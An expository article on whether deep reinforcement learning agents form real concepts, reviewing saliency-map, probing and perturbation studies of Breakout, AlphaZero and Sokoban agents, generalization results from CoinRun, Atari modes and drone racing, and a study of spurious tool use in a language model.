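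Tseng and colleagues propose calling a program "human-robust" if an ordinarily skilled person could never take over and, without hindsight, consistently do much better. KataGo fails this test because an amateur facing the ring attack can capture the group inside the ring first. But people would not be "KataGo-robust" either, because KataGo could take over from a professional in many positions and do better.

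The objection is therefore right that a weakness an adversary can exploit does not by itself prove a concept is missing. It applies less well to this weakness, because a novice can learn the defence from a brief explanation, while KataGo still lost to new rings after more than a year of training on examples.

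## What the network represents: the case of the Breakout tunnel

In Breakout, DQN learns to dig a tunnel through the wall. Researchers have looked inside agents to explain this success, much as the Go researchers looked inside KataGo to explain a mistake. An agent could dig the tunnel without representing the gap as a way through, so several teams used saliency maps to look for that representation.

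### How a saliency map is made

Greydanus and colleagues make their maps by blurring the image. For each frame of play, their program works as follows:

1. It blurs a small patch of the newest frame. A blur hides what is there without adding new shapes, as a grey square would.
2. It runs the network on the original and the blurred version and compares the outputs.
3. It repeats this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 256 places in an 80-by-80 image, and colours each place by the size of the change.

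The score for the place $(i,j)$ at time $t$ is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

where $\pi_u$ stands for the actor's outputs before the network turns them into probabilities, $I_{1:t}$ for the frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ for the same frames with the patch blurred in the last one. The same calculation on the critic's value estimate gives a second map.

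A bright patch means that blurring it changes the output, but a dark patch is harder to interpret. In Pong, the actor's map lit up the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the approaching ball. Greydanus and colleagues attribute this to the ball's predictable path, which the agent doesn't need to check in every frame. Their network also has a memory, and since the method blurs only the newest frame, its memory may still hold the ball's rough position.

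Gradient maps measure something else, namely how fast the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. A third method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), divides the output itself among the pixels. It starts from the value of the chosen action and works backwards through the layers. Each unit $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ to the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

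$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The total relevance stays the same at each layer down to the pixels.

### The tunnel lights up

Greydanus and colleagues trained an A3C agent on Breakout for 40 million frames. The agent seemed to switch into a "tunneling mode" within a single frame, though they had expected possible tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game. In their example, the critic's saliency map was nearly blank at first. Twenty frames later it lit up at the far left of the wall and stayed lit for the next 70 frames.

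This was the critic's map, so it shows that the predicted score depended on that part of the wall. The actor's map, which is the one relevant to aiming, came to centre on the ball and paddle during training.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, followed the tunnel through training with LRP. They trained DQN six times for 200 epochs of 100,000 updates each and saved the network after every epoch. Then they gave all the saved networks the same frames, taken from a game that a fully trained network had played. Any change in the maps therefore came from the networks and not from what was on the screen. For each object they calculated

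$$r = \frac{\text{relevance on object}}{\text{total relevance in frame}} \times \frac{\text{area of frame}}{\text{area of object}}$$

so that a value of 1 means the object's pixels matter as much as the average pixel. Relevance rose first on the ball and a few epochs later on the paddle. After about 50 epochs it began to rise on the tunnel, which they defined as the cleared parts of the leftmost and rightmost columns of bricks. It levelled off at around epoch 80. A smaller network, with one fully connected layer instead of two, picked out the ball and paddle early but never the tunnel. It also missed about one ball in four.

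The order makes sense, since the ball predicts points immediately and the tunnel leads to them only much later. But when Lapuschkin and colleagues made gradient maps of the same six agents, none of the maps showed any weight on the tunnel. They prefer LRP because its maps are sharper and line up better with the objects. Those qualities make the maps easier to read, but highlighting what a person expected to see does not make a map more accurate.

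Relevance on the tunnel is particularly hard to interpret with the team's method. Empty space in Breakout is black, which the network receives as zero, and the ordinary rule assigns no relevance to a zero input. For the lowest layer, the team therefore used a rule that distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores pixel values. A first-layer filter covers eight by eight pixels, but a gap one brick wide is only about four pixels across in the shrunken image, so some of the relevance assigned to the tunnel may belong to the bricks beside it.

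The same agents often failed to serve a new ball if they had lost the previous one late in the game with the paddle far from the centre. In a recorded case, the paddle had run into the right-hand edge while chasing a ball. The agent kept choosing "right", but the paddle couldn't move, so the picture stayed the same and the agent repeated its choice. The team had made one action in ten random, and only these random actions could break the deadlock. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the failure to a shortage of training data from nearly cleared screens. It suggests that the agents hadn't learned what the serve button does, since the button works the same way whatever the wall looks like.

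### Moving the tunnel

If the maps show that an agent recognises tunnels, a tunnel elsewhere on the screen should also be salient. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* tested this with an A2C agent and a version of Breakout that lets researchers edit the game state. The experiment started with a frame in which the tunnel was strongly salient. One version mirrored only the bricks from left to right, and a second also mirrored the ball and paddle, so that the whole situation was a mirror image of the original.

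The saliency didn't follow the tunnel in either version. When the researchers slid the bricks sideways a few pixels at a time, the tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, they repeated the test with the ball and paddle at the far left, but the saliency still didn't follow the tunnel. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on location, and that the popular idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels doesn't hold for all possible tunnels.

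This is good evidence against reading the original map as "the agent sees a tunnel". It is weaker evidence about what the agent would do, because the test measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball. The paper's own experiments in Amidar show that saliency does not always track behavior. The score display was often as salient as the player, so the authors altered it in four ways, for example by freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent got less reward, usually because it died early, and the size of the drop depended on the kind of alteration, yet the display's saliency hardly changed. Conversely, an agent might keep aiming at a mirrored tunnel even though its saliency map looks different.

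A second Amidar test shows how easily saliency maps can mislead a viewer. The maps seemed to highlight enemies more when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent watches for nearby threats. But over 1,000 frames, distance and saliency had no consistent relationship across the five enemies. Moving the enemies nearer or further away gave correlations between −0.06 and 0.04.

Researchers rarely ran checks like these. The paper's survey found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims had any further experimental support, and for one of them that support was more saliency maps from other games. Some claims could hardly be tested, such as one that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

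### The same game, four algorithms

The three tunnel studies used A3C, DQN and A2C, and the choice of algorithm matters a lot. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout. One was QR-DQN, a relative of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns for each action instead of an average. The convolutional layers and the large layer above them were the same for all four. Using LRP on a fixed set of 50 inputs, the paper added up the relevance on each object and called that object's share the agent's "attention" to it.

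They then changed the colour of the bricks. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which covers a similar number of pixels.

| Algorithm | Usual score | Attention on bricks | Bricks recoloured | Score display and wall recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | about 200 | about 60% | Near-total loss | No measurable effect |
| QR-DQN | about 400 | about 60% | Near-total loss | No measurable effect |
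| A2C | about 400 | about 20% | Little or no loss | No measurable effect |
| PPO | about 400 | about 20% | Little or no loss | No measurable effect |

In this case, an independent test confirmed a prediction based on a saliency map. Because every agent received the same images, the usual objection that such maps favour large or high-contrast objects is weaker. Three other saliency methods also showed DQN and QR-DQN relying heavily on the bricks, although one of them gave the bricks more weight in A2C and PPO than the other methods did.

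Skill can't explain the difference, since QR-DQN scored as well as the two algorithms that coped. Part of the cause seems to be the replay memory, which lets DQN and QR-DQN train on the same stored steps many times. Beylier and colleagues suspected that this gives rare but informative brick patterns too much influence, so they trained more agents with memories of 100 to a million steps. With larger memories, attention on the bricks rose from roughly 25% to 60%. DQN agents with small memories coped better with recoloured bricks than those with large memories and similar scores. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and the team trained only three agents for each memory size. Lapuschkin and colleagues had similarly found that relevance was less concentrated on the tunnel when DQN had a smaller memory.

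Even within one game, whether deep RL agents fail when the colours change therefore depends on the algorithm, on which object is recoloured, and sometimes on a setting such as the size of the memory. Recolouring the bricks did not affect PPO here, but in HackAtari an ordinary PPO agent lost nearly all its points when the paddle and ball were turned red. The two results are consistent if PPO relies on the ball and paddle and mostly ignores the bricks.

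Marcus treats coping with a change as the sign that an agent has a concept, but an agent can also cope because it makes little use of what changed. In Breakout, an agent can score well by returning every ball without aiming at particular bricks, and recolouring the bricks would not affect its play. The agents whose scores collapsed were the ones whose choices depended on the bricks. Their failure shows that whatever they had learned about bricks was tied to a particular colour, but the success of A2C and PPO isn't evidence that they had learned anything better.

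The mirror test provides only limited evidence for the original claim about tunnelling, because it used A2C, which attends little to bricks, while the claim was about DQN. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied DQN but never moved the tunnel. For DQN, the maps support only the claim that the edges of the wall come to matter late in training. It is still unknown whether the network represents a gap there, or would treat a gap in the middle in the same way.

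### Reading a concept from the activations

Unlike a saliency map, a probe tests whether the network holds a particular piece of information. Researchers record the network's internal activations $\mathbf{z}$ on many inputs, label each input with the concept they are looking for, and train a simple model to predict the label:

$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}^{T}\mathbf{z} + b$$

Researchers then test the probe on new inputs. The usual measure, $r^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average, and negative for one that does worse. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could compute the concept by itself.

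In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed a program that had learned chess only by playing against itself. They tested for concepts including whether a side has both bishops, whether the opponent threatens checkmate, and the overall score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, gives a position. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games. As controls, they probed the raw input and tried to predict random numbers.

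Many concepts were easier to read from the network's inner layers than from the input. For the Stockfish score, $r^2$ passed 0.75 after ten layers once the program had trained for 64,000 steps. Many concepts began to emerge at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. Even the probe's errors were informative. In all 12 of the extreme cases where it rated White's position too highly, White could capture Black's queen. The network had apparently taken the capture into account, while Stockfish leaves such exchanges to its search. (*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero and tested whether four top grandmasters could learn them.)

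Reward and self-play can therefore produce internal states that closely match human concepts, at least in chess. The evidence is thinner for Atari. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) probed PPO agents after 50 million frames and found that their activations did poorly compared with the baselines. The paper links this to Kansky and colleagues' argument that model-free agents have trouble encoding a game's state, but calls the result preliminary.

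World models do better. These are networks that learn to predict the next frames of a game, so that an agent can train inside the prediction. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two of them, IRIS and DIAMOND, on 10,000 frames of Breakout. These are the best $r^2$ values for linear probes:

| What the probe predicts | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
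| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paddle and score rows are the weakest evidence of what the networks represent, although they look the most impressive, because a probe can recover both directly from the screen. The ball rows are better evidence because the networks made the ball's position available in a form that the pixels did not. Zhang did not probe for a tunnel or for the layout of the bricks.

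A probe may find something that the network doesn't use. Another risk, which McGrath and colleagues point out, is that the probe may have found something that only correlates with the human concept, in both old and new positions.

### Changing the representation

Researchers can test whether a network uses a representation by altering that representation and observing the result. Zhang pushed IRIS's activations in the direction that a probe had linked to the ball or paddle. Larger pushes changed the predictions more, with correlations of 0.96 or higher. But a large enough push in almost any direction would probably disturb a network's predictions, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The size of the change also doesn't show whether the predicted ball moved to where the push should have sent it.

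*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter test. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent is model-free and has no built-in planner. Its recurrent network runs three rounds of computation before each move.

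Bush and colleagues guessed that such an agent might keep track of two facts about every square, namely the direction, if any, from which it will next step onto the square and the direction, if any, in which it will next push a box off it. Probes that used only the 32 activations at a square predicted both facts far better than probes on the raw board did. Across the whole board, the predictions looked like routes from boxes to targets. These routes became more accurate when the team made the agent wait five steps before moving.

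The team then tried to change the agent's plan. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at each square of the short route, and the vector for the direction they wanted at the start of the long route. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added vectors of similar size from untrained probes. Each figure below covers 200 levels and is an average over five probes.

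| Layer | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely from one to the next, so a test without them would have overstated the result. They still did much worse than the vectors being tested. Because the agent had to finish the puzzle, the change can't simply have disrupted the network, and the agent must have still played competently while following a different plan.

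In 2020, Marcus dismissed internal states that merely correlate with a model of the game. The Sokoban agent's states do more than correlate, because changing them changes the agent's behavior in the way their content predicts. This agent has learned more than a list of contingencies, but that doesn't show an Atari agent has. The Sokoban agent trained on many different levels, received a symbolic grid instead of pixels, and had a network whose layers match the board square by square. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but left open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

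### What each kind of test can find

An agent may score poorly after the paddle is raised because it has lost track of the paddle, or because it tracks the paddle but steers it badly. The score can't distinguish these cases, but evidence from inside the network can in principle. Such evidence can also show whether the agent has a concept it doesn't act on, and whether a success, such as PPO's with the recoloured bricks, depends on the concept being tested.

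But a probe can detect only what someone thought to look for. A failed probe may mean that the information is missing, or that the network stores it in a form too complicated for the probe to read. And if all the inputs come from the ordinary game, even a perfect result doesn't show how far the representation extends beyond it, which is the subject of Marcus's argument. A perturbation tests the whole agent, requires no guess about how the network stores information, and works on agents whose weights are secret.

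Probes and perturbations work best together. A researcher could train two probes to read the paddle's horizontal position in ordinary Breakout, one from a late layer of the network and the other from the raw pixels, and then raise the paddle. The pixel probe should fail because it has learned to use particular rows of the screen. If the network probe still gives the right position while the agent misses the ball, the network still represents where the paddle is, and the error is in how the agent chooses its actions.

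A researcher could first study the tunnel case without a probe, by mirroring the wall in front of a trained DQN agent and recording where the agent sends the ball. If the agent aims for the gap on the new side, a probe trained on gaps in some columns and tested on gaps in others could show whether the network represents gaps in general. Adding the probe's vector to the network's activations while the wall is intact would then test whether that representation influences where the agent aims.

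## Whether varied training removes the failures

Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *TOYBOX*, used only a PPO agent's behaviour to test where it aims. In an editable remake of Breakout, they picked one brick, cleared the rest of its column so that a single hit would complete a tunnel, and repeated this for every brick in the wall. The agent hit the ball to much the same places whatever the wall looked like. It did much better when they launched the ball at 72 different angles, although some of those angles may never have come up in training.

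Ordinary Breakout sends the ball in many directions but never moves the paddle out of its row. Agents may cope with new angles and fail with a raised paddle simply because their training varied the ball's direction but not the paddle's height. This is the main technical reply to Marcus, and Danny Lange hinted at it in 2020 when he blamed limited training data. An agent trained on one fixed game has overfitted, as any learner might, meaning it relies on details of its training that don't hold elsewhere. The proposed cure is more varied training, helped by regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting such details.

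### Memorised mazes

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained A3C agents on sets of 10 to 10,000 small mazes, then tested them on new mazes from the same generator. In each maze the agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones, and the best possible reward was always 2.1.

They also measured how much the agents could memorise. In a second group of training mazes, each object had a 50% chance of switching between good and bad, and it kept the resulting value whenever the maze came up again. An object's appearance then doesn't predict its value, so an agent can score well only by memorising individual mazes. The table shows the average reward of the best three agents on the easiest type of maze.

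| Training mazes | Normal rewards: training | Normal rewards: new mazes | Random rewards: training | Random rewards: new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, every agent had a perfect training score, whether it had learned a general rule or memorised ten mazes. Sticky actions, where the program randomly repeats some of the agent's actions, didn't reveal the memorisation, because agents trained on only ten mazes still scored well on those mazes. DQN's success with sticky actions shows that it was not replaying a fixed sequence of button presses like the Brute, but doesn't rule out this more flexible kind of memorisation.

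The network's design also affected scores. Among agents trained on 1,000 normal mazes, those with convolutional layers scored 2.0 on new mazes, while those without them scored 1.6. Convolutional layers apply the same filters at every position, and an object's value didn't depend on its position, so agents with these layers started with part of what the others had to learn from examples.

*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that agents trained on only one level of a Zelda-like game came close to the maximum score on that level but often did worse than random play on others. Training on four levels helped only slightly.

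### Regularisation and the built-in Atari variants

Many Atari games came with alternative modes, which their designers added to entertain people. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, used these modes as tests that no AI researcher had designed. They trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default mode of four games, then tested it in other modes and averaged the results over five training runs.

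They repeated this with two kinds of regularisation. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't depend on just a few of them. An $L_2$ penalty favours small weights by adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ to the training loss, where $\theta$ is the vector of the network's weights.

| Test mode | Ordinary DQN | Regularised DQN | New DQN trained in this mode |
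|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: some cars change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 |
| Freeway: more and faster traffic, with buses | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Breakout: bricks invisible until a hit | 43.4 | 31.0 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders: shields move sideways | 258.9 | 456.0 | 753.6 |
| Space Invaders: aliens invisible until a hit | 179.0 | 290.0 | 518.0 |

In two of the Freeway modes, the ordinary agent's test score rose early in training and then fell as training on the default mode continued, a typical sign of overfitting. Regularisation raised most of the scores but lowered the Breakout score, and the regularised agents usually still scored well below agents trained in the new mode. Farebrother and colleagues conclude that regularisation alone is not enough.

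They also retrained the agents in the new modes and compared them with new agents. In Space Invaders with moving shields, the ordinary trained agent scored 618 after 10 million more frames, while a new agent scored 204 after the same amount of training. In Breakout with invisible bricks, the trained agent scored 11.5 and the new agent 17.7, so the earlier training gave no advantage. A regularised agent scored 48.2 in the same Breakout mode.

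The Space Invaders result suggests that an agent can score poorly zero-shot and still have learned something general. What carried over may not have been a concept, since features as simple as edge detectors could also speed up retraining.

### How many levels are enough

CoinRun can provide far more variety than Atari's modes. For *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on different numbers of CoinRun levels for 256 million steps, then tested them on new levels. They compared the three-layer convolutional network from the DQN work with the deeper one from IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of new levels the agents solved.

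| Training levels | DQN's network | IMPALA's network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 70.5 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 72.5 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 78.4 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 87.6 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.0 | 98.3 |

The generator can start from $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) different numbers, so 16,000 levels are fewer than four in every million. An agent that trains on those levels and solves 97.8% of the rest can't be relying on memories of individual levels. Marcus's phrase "specific contingencies for particular scenarios" describes such an agent poorly, even if it fits one that trained on a single layout.

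The number of training levels an agent needs to handle new ones depends on the task. In a maze game where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, it solved 68% of new mazes after training on 1,000 mazes and reached 99% only after training on 128,000. Cobbe later extended the approach to Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels.

Dropout, weight penalties and covering random patches of the image with coloured blocks all improved results on new levels for agents trained on a fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels. Making the agents' actions more random during training helped more than any of these. Random starts improved test scores only a little in the maze study, but this does not necessarily conflict with the CoinRun result. Zhang and colleagues were mainly asking whether randomness prevents memorisation, and an agent can memorise its training levels and still learn something general.

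Tests with simple graphics may overstate how well varied training prevents these failures. Zhang (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, reports that deep RL generalised well in simulated environments once training was diverse enough, but overfitted more when observations came from natural images.

### Limited training leaves the rules uncertain

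Ghosh and colleagues argued in 2021 that a limited set of training levels can turn a fully observed task into a partly unobserved one. The agent may see everything on the screen and still be unable to tell which of several possible games it is playing, because its training fits all of them. The best policy then has to hedge. If $D$ is the training experience, $M$ a possible game, and $J_M(\pi)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ in that game, the agent should look for

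$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

which is the policy with the best average return over all the games that fit its experience, weighted by how probable each one is.

Suppose an agent has to leave a room with a red door and a blue door, only one of which opens. The agent earns 10 points for leaving, loses 1 point for each attempt, and has ten attempts. In every training level, the red door is on the left and it opens, so the training levels fit both "the red door opens" and "the left door opens". In a new level, the red door is on the right. Assume the red-door rule has a 70% probability of being correct.

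| Policy | Average score in training | Expected score in the new level |
|---|---|---|
| Always try the red door | 9 | 3.3 |
| Choose a door at random each time | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Try the red door, then switch if it stays shut | 9 | 8.7 |

Always trying the red door earns 9 points if the red-door rule is correct and loses 10 if it isn't, so its expected score is $0.7 \times 9 - 0.3 \times 10 = 3.3$. The policy that switches earns 9 or 8, for an average of 8.7. But in training the first attempt always works, so the agent is never rewarded for learning to switch, and it scores lower if it chooses at random. An agent that perfects its training score can therefore end up with the worst of the three policies for a new level.

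Switching also requires memory, because the room looks the same after a failed attempt. The DQN agents that got stuck pressing "right" at the edge of the screen had this problem, and only random actions freed them. This may partly explain why more random behaviour helped so much in CoinRun.

The argument supports the claim that any learner could fail this way, but learners can still begin with different beliefs about how likely each game is. A person who has used many doors, for example, would already have strong expectations about whether colour or side matters.

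Hedging is also limited because it works only if the agent can recover from a mistake, and a drone that flies into a gate can't. More levels can remove the uncertainty if they separate the competing rules. More rooms with the red door on the left would not help, because going left and going to the red door would still lead to the same place. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which derives a training method from a related theory, uses an agent trained on unlimited CoinRun levels as its gold standard.

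### Training across many tasks

Researchers have since trained agents on much more varied tasks. In 2023, *Investigating Multi-task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reported training IMPALA on several variants of an Atari game and testing it on the others. Given the same total amount of training data, agents trained on more variants generalised better. This advantage could persist after 200 million frames of further training on a new variant. Larger networks were essential as the number of variants grew, which fits the CoinRun results.

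In XLand, a universe of generated three-dimensional tasks introduced in 2021, the player's goal changes between games, whereas it stays the same in every CoinRun level. Agents trained in XLand earned some reward in every held-out test level that people could solve, and could play hide-and-seek and capture the flag without having trained on them. However, earning some reward doesn't require playing well, and the held-out games came from the same universe as the training games.

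Other researchers use a learned curriculum, in which a program chooses the training tasks and gives priority to situations where the agent still seems to have something to learn. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on recorded play from Procgen games. They then trained an agent entirely inside the model's predictions, returning it more often to starting points from which play had gone better than the agent had estimated. The agent generalised better to new levels of the same games than agents trained with earlier methods.

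The clearest demonstration on real hardware comes from drone racing. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 96 simulated tracks at a time. When the policy's reward on a track stopped changing, the program was likely to replace that track with a new one, and it made about 3,000 such replacements. They tested the policy on 40 new tracks, with 25 flights on each.

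| Policy | Successful flights on new tracks |
|---|---|
| Trained on one track | 0.0% |
| Earlier method for adapting the training tracks | 2.4% |
| New method, with gate positions as input | 69.8% |
| New method, with camera images and some motion data | 60.8% |

The first three policies received the same kind of input, including the positions of the next gate's corners relative to the drone. With this input, the agent doesn't have to learn that a gate works the same way anywhere in the room. The single-track policy still failed, so the input alone can't explain the new policy's success.

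The single-track policy also failed when Green and colleagues added an extra gate on the path it already flew. It cleared the gate and then crashed, although it only had to continue as before. The extra gate is comparable to the filled segment in Amidar. Training on many tracks largely fixed the underlying problem. The new policy completed every flight on four real tracks designed by people, and in simulation it was only about 15% slower than policies specialised for each track.

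The results depended on how the tracks were varied. Placing gates at random, instead of along smooth curves that a drone could follow, halved the policy's overall score for success and speed. Training also had to include all the tracks at once, because an agent that trained on four tracks one after another lost the ability to fly each one as soon as it moved on to the next.

### How far the tests were from training

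None of these successes is directly comparable to raising the paddle, because the agents trained on changes similar to those in the test.

| Agents | What training varied | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| A3C in mazes | Layout and objects | More mazes from the same generator |
| PPO in CoinRun | Layout and obstacles | More levels from the same generator |
| DQN in Atari modes | Nothing beyond ordinary play | Speeds, sprites, hidden objects |
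| IMPALA on Atari variants | Several variants of a game | Other variants of the same game |
| XLand agents | Tasks in one universe | Held-out tasks from that universe |
| Agents trained in a world model | Recorded levels | New levels of the same games |
| Drone policy | Positions and directions of gates | 31 tracks from the same generator and 9 designed by people |

Only DQN was clearly tested on kinds of change that its training had never varied, and its training had no special variety. The drone was tested on human-designed tracks that the generator had not produced, but the team had tuned the generator to make tracks like those people build. Green and colleagues say they have not yet established how the policy handles new families of tracks, moving gates or unfamiliar obstacles.

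The Atari variants are harder to classify. According to *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022), the designers made them by combining a small number of changes, so a variant can be new to an agent that has already met each of its changes separately. Success on such a variant would be evidence that the agent can recombine what it has learned, which matters on some accounts of concepts, but not that it can handle a new kind of change. The paper also reports that agents trained on the basic games can sometimes play the variants zero-shot, and that the results depend heavily on which changes are combined.

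### A wider approximation, or a concept?

A critic can accept all these results and still argue that varied training only widens the range in which the agent's approximation works. Marcus's copying network would handle odd numbers if its training included them, but this wouldn't show that it had learned the rule "copy the input". Similarly, an agent trained with the paddle at twenty heights might handle a twenty-first without having a general concept of a paddle. The designer also has to decide what to vary, so part of the agent's robustness comes from the designer's knowledge of what might change.

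Researchers can answer that human concepts also come from varied experience. The participants in the HackAtari study had never played Freeway with stopped cars, but they had often seen stopped cars elsewhere. Their success therefore doesn't show that people can handle kinds of change they have never experienced. Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *PlayTrain*, give an idea of how much prior knowledge people bring to a new game. They had 20 people play a remake of CoinRun for 100 seconds after explaining only the controls. IMPALA needed 81 million steps to match their average score, and PPO never matched it.

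People overfit too. Zhang and colleagues mention a bicycle with reversed steering, on which turning the handlebars left turns the front wheel right. An experienced cyclist can take months to learn to ride it. But the cyclist still recognises the bicycle and can explain what is wrong with it, so the overfitting affects the skill of riding and not the concept of a bicycle. People also keep most of what they learn when their experiences come one after another, which the drone agent could not do.

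The two views make different predictions about a kind of change that was never varied in training. Breakout would allow a direct test:

1. Train several groups of agents with the paddle always in its usual row. For one group, keep everything else fixed as well. For the others, vary one, three or five other features, such as the colours, the brick layout, the ball's speed, the ball's size and the paddle's width.
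2. Train a reference group with the paddle at many heights, to show what score is possible.
3. Raise the paddle and test every group zero-shot.
4. Repeat the experiment with a different feature held fixed each time, so that the result doesn't depend on paddle height alone.

If the critic is right that varied training only widens the range over which an agent's approximation works, varying the other features should barely improve scores with a raised paddle. If the researchers are right that it leads agents to represent the paddle as an object with its own position, scores should rise towards the reference group's as more of the other features vary. For example, if the reference group scored 300, scores of 5, 8, 10 and 12 across the other groups would favour the critic, and scores of 5, 60, 150 and 240 would favour the researchers.

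The held-out feature must stay fixed during training. Shifting the whole image up or down is a common way to add variety, but it would also show the network the paddle at new heights. A network designed to treat every position alike might pass without any added variety, in which case its success would be due to its design, as with Schema Networks. The group trained without added variety would show whether this was the case.

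The moved-coin experiment comes closest to such a test, because its training levels varied in everything except the coin's position at the far end. The agents did not go after the coin when it was moved, which supports the critic's view, but the training reward had also left it ambiguous whether the goal was the coin or the far end. Raising the paddle would be a fairer test in this respect, because the player would still have to return the ball and break the bricks.

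*Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, however, describes a network pre-trained on 10 million steps from 50 Atari games. Learning to identify objects and follow how a scene changes over time helped across different kinds of environment, while learning about specific tasks helped only in environments similar to those it had trained on. This suggests that what an agent learns from varied experience matters as well as how varied the experience is, though the study did not test zero-shot performance on a single held-out change.

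Building the necessary versions of Breakout is no longer very difficult. With PlayTrain, a language model can usually produce a variant of an existing game from one written request. Truong and colleagues used it to make a version of Breakout with smaller bricks and three balls. They trained new agents on this variant but did not test whether agents trained on the original game could play it.

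## The same tests on language-model agents and robots

In the game experiments, nearly every agent began with random weights, so whatever it knew about paddles or cars came from playing. Many agents of 2025 and 2026 start instead from a network pretrained on huge collections of text, images or recorded robot movements, which reinforcement learning then adjusts. For language models, a common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several answers to the same question, each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

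$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are right and get a reward of 1, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the update makes the right ones more likely. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, even if half the answers included unnecessary steps.

Pretraining changes what a perturbation test can show. If a pretrained model still succeeds when the task is changed, the concept may come from pretraining, and reinforcement learning may only have taught the model when to use it. If the model fails, it may still have the concept but have learned to use it at the wrong times. Testing the model before and after reinforcement learning helps separate these possibilities.

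### Calling a tool because of a label

*Spurious Tool Use* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The model could call a web search or a Python interpreter. In each training run, the researchers added one cue to all the questions of one kind, such as a line imitating a web index entry at the start of every factual question. This line appeared on questions where searching helps, but it had no bearing on whether a question needed a search.

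They then gave the trained model maths problems with and without the cue. The table shows how often it searched the web.

| Cue planted in factual questions | DeepMath, with / without cue | GSM8K (school problems), with / without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
| Imitation web-index entry | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
| The label "reference" | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |

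Before reinforcement learning, the model searched at most 0.4% of the time, with or without the cues, so the habit came from the training. As in Pong, the score could hide the habit, because the model's accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the web-index cue and 84.4% without it.

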